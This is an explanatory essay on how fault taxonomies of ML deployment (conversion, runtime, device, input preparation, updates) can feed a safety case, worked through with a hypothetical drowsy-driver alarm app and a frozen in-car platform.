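The app's developer can meet the first two requirements on any phone. She can also bundle LiteRT with the app, so the runtime changes only when she releases an update. Running the model only on the CPU avoids the graphics driver and its compiler. In the earlier example with 720 configurations, using one backend and one precision would leave 80 combinations of phone model and system version. Supporting five phones and two system versions would leave 10, which a small team could test by hand before every release.

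These limits exclude patients with other phones, and the CPU may be slower. The developer also has to decide what the app does after a system update. It could refuse to analyse photographs until the company has tested the new version, but a patient might then miss a diagnosis the app would have made correctly. A known-answer test on the phone could shorten the wait, though it would cover far fewer pictures than the company's tests.

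The developer could add phones over time through a change control plan, provided the FDA accepts the tests that each new phone model must pass. Those tests should begin with the camera, because two phones can take different photographs of the same skin even when the software is frozen. The developer could instead run the deep learning model on its own servers, where it controls the hardware and every update. The app would then need an internet connection, and patients would have to send the developer photographs of their skin.

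## How much can a fault taxonomy add to a safety case?

Safety standards mostly leave developers to argue that test results from one copy of a model also apply to another. Developers usually make this argument in a safety case, which sets out, with evidence, why a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A fault taxonomy is a good source of things that might go wrong on a user's phone. But a safety case must also cover how often these problems happen and how much harm they do, and a taxonomy contains much less about that.

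### The claim and its parts

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides argument patterns for machine learning components and a process for collecting the evidence. The process has six stages and produces 34 items of evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies this method to a system that brakes for pedestrians.

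In the version of this process that *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes, independent testers verify the model before deployment. Other engineers develop the platform in parallel, and the two come together only at the deployment stage. Much of the evidence about the model therefore dates from before it ran on its platform. To use that evidence, the developer needs a further claim, roughly as follows:

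> On every supported platform, the safety properties shown for the reference implementation still hold, or the system detects the failure and handles it safely.

The claim has five parts, and each needs its own evidence.

| Part | What has to be true | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversion | The converted model makes the same safety-relevant decisions as the reference | Comparison of the final, quantized file with the reference on many recorded inputs |
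| Runtime | The runtime executes that file correctly on each backend | Layer-by-layer comparisons, and runs as long as real use |
| Device | Each supported device gives the right answers fast enough | Tests on every supported model, and a self-test on the user's own device |
| Input preparation | The model receives inputs in the form it was trained on | Tests that start from raw camera pictures |
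| Updates | Earlier evidence still applies after a change, or the system stops until someone has repeated the tests | A record of all versions, and a rule for which tests to repeat |

All five have to hold. If a company is 99% sure of each, it may be only 95% sure of the whole claim, because in the worst case the five doubts add up.

The part about devices is the most demanding for a phone app. In the aviation process that Valot and colleagues follow, the "target model" includes the hardware, the software and their configuration. By that definition, the same file on two kinds of phone counts as two target models. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, similarly treats a change to any safety-relevant component as creating a new unit that needs assessment. For a phone app, such changes would include many operating system updates.

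### An app that warns a drowsy driver

Suppose a company sells an app for a phone mounted on the dashboard. The front camera takes 10 pictures a second, and a small model estimates the probability that the driver's eyes are closed. If the estimate stays above 0.8 for 15 pictures in a row (1.5 seconds), the app sounds an alarm. At 100 km/h the car travels about 42 metres in that time. The company has tested the reference implementation on recorded drives and is satisfied with the results.

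The taxonomies contain many categories that could affect this app. The table works through one invented fault from each of five.

| Fault category | Deviation | Effect on the driver | Means of detection | Remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crash | A memory leak stops the app after 90 minutes | No alarm for the rest of the drive | A separate process sounds a tone when the results stop | The phone may close both processes at once |
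| Slow inference | The model moves to the CPU and handles 2 pictures a second | The alarm comes after 7.5 seconds, or about 208 metres | The app times every picture | The phone may overheat and slow down just as the driver falls asleep |
| Wrong model from the converter | Scores are too low for drivers with glasses | Late or missing alarms on every phone | Comparison with the reference before release | Some kinds of glasses or lighting may be missing from the recordings |
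| Different results between backends | With one graphics driver, the eyes always count as open | The alarm never sounds on those phones | Known-answer pictures when the app starts | The fault may begin later or affect only a few pictures |
| Wrong input preparation | The picture is sideways when the phone is mounted sideways | The alarm never sounds in that position | Tests with raw pictures in every orientation | An untested phone may store its pictures differently |

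The categories in the left-hand column come from the taxonomies, but the company has to work out the rest from what the app does. The same category can also have the opposite effect. A mistake in input preparation might raise the scores and set off the alarm every few minutes, and the driver might then switch the app off.

In the row about slow inference, every answer is correct but the alarm comes six seconds late, so a safety case has to treat speed as a safety matter. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026), which deals with industrial computers, recommends treating a silent fallback to the CPU as a defect, because such a system may appear to work in light testing and then miss its time limits in the field.

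### When is a crash the safer failure?

If the app crashes and a loud tone alerts the driver that monitoring has stopped, she is roughly as safe as she would have been without it. She can restart the app or take a break. If she has already fallen asleep, the tone may even wake her.

The same crash is dangerous if the last picture stays on the screen with a green "monitoring" symbol beside it, because the driver may keep going, trusting the app to warn her. A written error message would not help much more, since a drowsy driver may not be looking at the phone. The app could send a signal to a separate process after every picture, and that process could sound the tone if no signal arrives for one second. The company would have to test this on each supported phone by deliberately stopping the app.

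Crashes that happen early are easier still to handle. Liu and colleagues recorded 603 crashes in language model engines, 240 of which occurred while people were setting up the engine or converting a model. A crash during conversion would happen at the company's office and never reach a driver. A crash at the start of a journey would at least happen before the driver depended on the app.

Liu and colleagues call crashes the most harmful symptom because they make a service unavailable. They also advise engine makers to take all bugs equally seriously, since any of them might cause a crash. This is reasonable for a service that answers questions, but the company with the drowsiness app should rank an announced crash well below an alarm that silently fails. A severity ranking from one kind of product can be wrong for another, even when both have the same fault.

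### Three studies with similar shares of silent faults

The studies of phones, browsers and language model engines each have categories for software that kept running but did the wrong thing. The shares in these categories look very similar across the studies. The totals in the last column also include slow or otherwise abnormal performance, which matters for the drowsiness app.

| Study | Categories counted | Cases | Share | Share with performance faults |
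| --- | --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Chen and colleagues | Unexpected models and results | 45 of 304 faults | 14.8% | 20.1% |
| Quan and colleagues | Incorrect functionality | 111 of 700 faults | 15.9% | 22.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Unexpected outputs and silent errors | 134 of 932 symptoms | 14.4% | 20.1% |

The categories don't match exactly, though. Chen and colleagues' 45 cases include 6 in which the converted model was not what the developer expected, for example because an output had changed shape. Quan and colleagues' 111 include cases of poor accuracy that may be unrelated to the platform. They also include a failure to switch from the WebGL backend to the CPU, which Liu and colleagues would probably have called a "feature failure". Liu and colleagues' 107 feature failures are not in the table, and adding them would raise that study's share from 14% to 26%. Some of the unexpected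 outputs in that study were also not silent, since any user can see that a reply is gibberish.

The similarity disappears under a narrower definition. Only 38 of the browser faults (5.4%) were differences between backends, platforms or devices. In the engine study, 17 cases (1.8% of symptoms) involved text that changed with the set-up even with randomness turned off. The phone study has no separate count of these faults.

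The performance figures also count different kinds of faults. Chen and colleagues' 20.1% covers every fault without an explicit error or crash. The browser figure adds only the 45 cases of slow execution, while the engine figure adds all 53 cases of abnormal performance, some of which involved memory or other resource use.

Even a perfect match would not give a failure rate, because these percentages are shares of reported faults, not of uses. Suppose 15% of the faults in each of two drowsiness apps are silent, but one app fails in some way every 1,000 hours of driving and the other every 100,000. The first then fails silently about every 6,700 hours and the second about every 670,000, a hundredfold difference despite the same share. The reports also passed through different filters, which favour faults that people notice.

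A company can reasonably conclude that testing only for crashes would miss an important group of faults, but it can't use the 15% figure as a probability in a safety case.

### What a taxonomy can contribute

A simple model of the risk helps to separate what a taxonomy supplies from what it lacks:

$$\text{harm per hour} = \sum_c \lambda_c\,(1-d_c)\,s_c$$

The sum runs over all fault categories *c*. For each category, λ is how often such a fault appears per hour of driving, *d* is the share of these cases that the app detects and handles in time, and *s* is the probability that an undetected case leads to harm.

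A taxonomy supplies a list of categories to sum over. Humbatova and colleagues suggest that testers use theirs as a checklist. With a checklist, the company behind the drowsiness app could think to try the phone in both orientations or leave the app running for three hours. Few people would think of all such tests without seeing what had gone wrong elsewhere.

A taxonomy can also guide automatic tests, as it did when Liu and colleagues found two bugs in llama.cpp. They varied the settings because their data had shown that configuration was a common source of bugs. The result is small, the test was preliminary, and they did not compare it with tests designed without the taxonomy.

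The third use is fault injection, in which engineers deliberately introduce faults to see whether the safeguards catch them. The drowsiness team could rotate the pictures, slow the model down, disable a backend or give one layer the weights of another. The company could then estimate *d* from the results. If the app catches all of 60 injected faults, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of faults it misses is about 5%. That limit applies to real faults only if they resemble the injected ones.

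Humbatova and colleagues found that existing mutation operators, which are artificial changes used to test deep learning systems, matched only 6 of the 92 lowest-level categories in their taxonomy. Operators that change a model's weights after training matched none. However, the taxonomy covers faults in building models, and weight changes may be more realistic for deployment, as in the TensorFlow.js cache fault that gave one layer another layer's weights. Fault benchmarks also need checking, since Jahangirova and colleagues found that most of the faults they examined did not fully match the original reports or lacked realistic data.

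### What is missing

The taxonomies contain no usable value for λ, because nobody counted the hours of use. That value alone can decide whether a product is acceptable. Suppose a silent backend fault manifests once in 10,000 hours, the app catches 90% of cases, and one in 1,000 undetected cases ends in a collision. The result is one collision in 100 million hours. If the fault manifests once in 100 hours instead, the result is one collision in a million hours, and the same taxonomy is compatible with both rates.

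Data on severity, *s*, are also missing or measure something other than what a safety case needs. Humbatova and colleagues asked developers to rate the severity of fault categories they had encountered. For wrong inputs to a layer or function, 62% of the ratings were "minor" and only 8% "critical" (8 people and 1 person, judging by the size of the survey). The developers were rating trouble in their own projects, but a wrong input could still silence the drowsiness alarm completely. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) summarizes an older study by Thung and colleagues, which recorded the severity of 500 bugs in three machine learning systems and found that incorrectly implemented algorithms were the most severe. But severity in a bug report also usually reflects developers' priorities.

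The list of categories is also incomplete, because the deployment studies relied on public reports and did not interview developers. The sum therefore omits any unlisted category, however dangerous.

Sorting faults into categories can also obscure how they combine. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites Timperley and colleagues' study of 221 bugs in seven robotics systems. Failures often involved several communicating components, even when the fix was in a single file. In the drowsiness app, a slow backend might make pictures queue up, and the alarm code might discard the oldest ones. The company would have to test the two parts together to find this problem.

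### Could field data or interviews fill the gaps?

Field data can supply the missing hours or miles. *Machine Learning Testing* describes Banerjee and colleagues' study of 12 manufacturers' automated cars, which had driven 1,116,605 miles in California. The researchers sorted the causes of disengagements, in which control passes from the software to the human driver, into 10 types. Knowing the distance, they could in principle calculate a rate for each type. But a disengagement happens only when the software or the driver notices a problem, so a silent fault that caused no trouble at the time is not recorded.

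The drowsiness company could collect its own data, but rare failures take a long time to measure. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous silent failures occur less than once in 10 million hours, it would need about 30 million hours without one. With 10,000 users who each drive 300 hours a year, that would take ten years. An update might also invalidate some of the data, and the company would have to be sure it had noticed every failure.

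Medicine has a much larger reporting system, the FDA's MAUDE database, which collects reports of suspected harm and malfunctions from manufacturers, hospitals and others. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) uses 8,617 of these reports, all about catheters that remove blood clots. Because MAUDE doesn't record how many procedures took place, the paper ranks problems by relative frequency and doesn't present the results as absolute risks. Manufacturers also differ in how readily they report.

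Other users of the database are similarly cautious. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015) treats its counts as lower bounds because of underreporting. *MADE* (2026) warns that some labels come from manufacturers that may have an interest in the outcome, and that apparently only one person labelled each report. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) combines MAUDE with the FDA's list of AI devices, which is incomplete. The report fields it describes include the device, the manufacturer, the type of event and a written account. None of these fields is specifically for a phone's chip or graphics driver, so to identify them researchers would depend on someone mentioning them in the written account.

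Simulation is one way to estimate severity. *DriveFuzz* (2022) generates difficult traffic situations and traces any misbehaviour of the driving software back to a bug. It found 34 bugs, and checking for collisions helped to detect 76% of them. Every bug that made the car leave its lane also caused a collision. The drowsiness company could similarly replay recorded drives with an injected fault and measure how much later the alarm sounds. It would also have to check the replay software, since three of the 34 bugs *DriveFuzz* found were in the simulator.

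There are also taxonomies of faults in software that drives cars. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes one by Garcia and colleagues, who classified 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. They grouped the symptoms by effect, such as wrong speed or a wrong path. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) links types of fix in the same two systems to 2,473 instances of symptoms, including trouble with stopping, obstacles and lane position. These symptoms are much closer to harm than "unexpected result".

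The survey also covers a study by Tang and colleagues of 235 bugs in openpilot, a driver-assistance system. The largest group, 31%, concerned the interface with different models of car. Like an app that runs on many phones, openpilot has to work on hardware that its developers did not choose. But none of these taxonomies has a separate category for faults in which the same trained model gives different results on different platforms. All three systems are open source, so commercial products may fail in other ways.

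Interviews could reveal faults that companies never publish. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) shows that practitioners are willing to talk. It reports interviews with 16 practitioners from nine organizations, including nine people who worked on automotive and safety-critical AI. The subject was data quality, though, and there seems to be no comparable study of platform-dependent faults. Interviews would make the list of fault categories more complete, but they rely on memory, so they can't replace a count of failures per hour.

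So the reply is partly right. Researchers have collected data on exposure, severity and safety-critical products, but separately and for different systems. Nobody seems to have combined all three kinds of data for platform-dependent faults in one product.

### Which faults survive on a frozen platform?

If a carmaker built the drowsiness alarm into the car, with one camera, one computer and fixed software, some fault categories from the consumer studies would matter much less.

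| Fault category | On a frozen platform | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Browser incompatibility | Disappears | There is no browser, or only one version |
| Device or driver incompatibility | Mostly disappears | The maker tests the only device, and can choose another before release |
| Mismatched library versions | Mostly disappears | The versions stay as they were in testing |
| Wrong model from the converter | Remains | Every car has the same wrong file |
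| Compiler or optimizer fault | Remains | Every car has the same wrong instructions |
| Bad quantization settings | Remains | The settings are part of the model file |
| Wrong input preparation | Remains | The maker still has to write this code |
| Memory leak | Remains | It depends on running time as well as on the device |

Freezing the platform means that, barring broken parts, each of these faults is in every car or in none, so a test on one car can count for the rest. It doesn't repair any of the faults, though, and one that the tests miss will affect the whole fleet.

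By the earlier narrow count, 142 of Quan and colleagues' 700 browser faults probably depended on the platform. Freezing the platform would eliminate most of these, but would not by itself eliminate the other 558. It would also restrict some common remedies. Of the 539 faults with a common type of fix, developers resolved 169 (31%) by changing a software version, device, browser or backend. The carmaker can make such changes freely during development, but after release it must repeat tests for each one.

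Input preparation deserves particular attention because correcting the code that handles inputs and outputs fixed about half of the unexpected results in the phone study. A car's computer needs such code too, and a mistake in it would likewise raise no error.

A fault mechanism found in consumer software carries over to a safety-critical product if the product contains the part in which the fault arose. A carmaker that uses LiteRT should therefore study faults in TensorFlow Lite, while one that generates its own C code can ignore many of those faults but still has to put the colour channels in the right order.

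Frequencies carry over much less well. Humbatova and colleagues interviewed experienced Stack Overflow users, one of whom said that the site's questions come mostly from beginners. Another called the site and industry "completely different worlds". Engineers on a braking system presumably make fewer beginners' mistakes, and reviews and tests on the target hardware should catch many of the rest. The remaining faults may therefore be the subtle ones, so the share of silent faults could be higher than 15% even if there are far fewer faults in total.

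Published work on fixed devices does little to show how much a fault taxonomy can add to a safety case. According to *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (2026), many demonstrations of models on small embedded computers report only accuracy, leaving out speed, memory use, the resources needed to prepare the input, and how the system fails.
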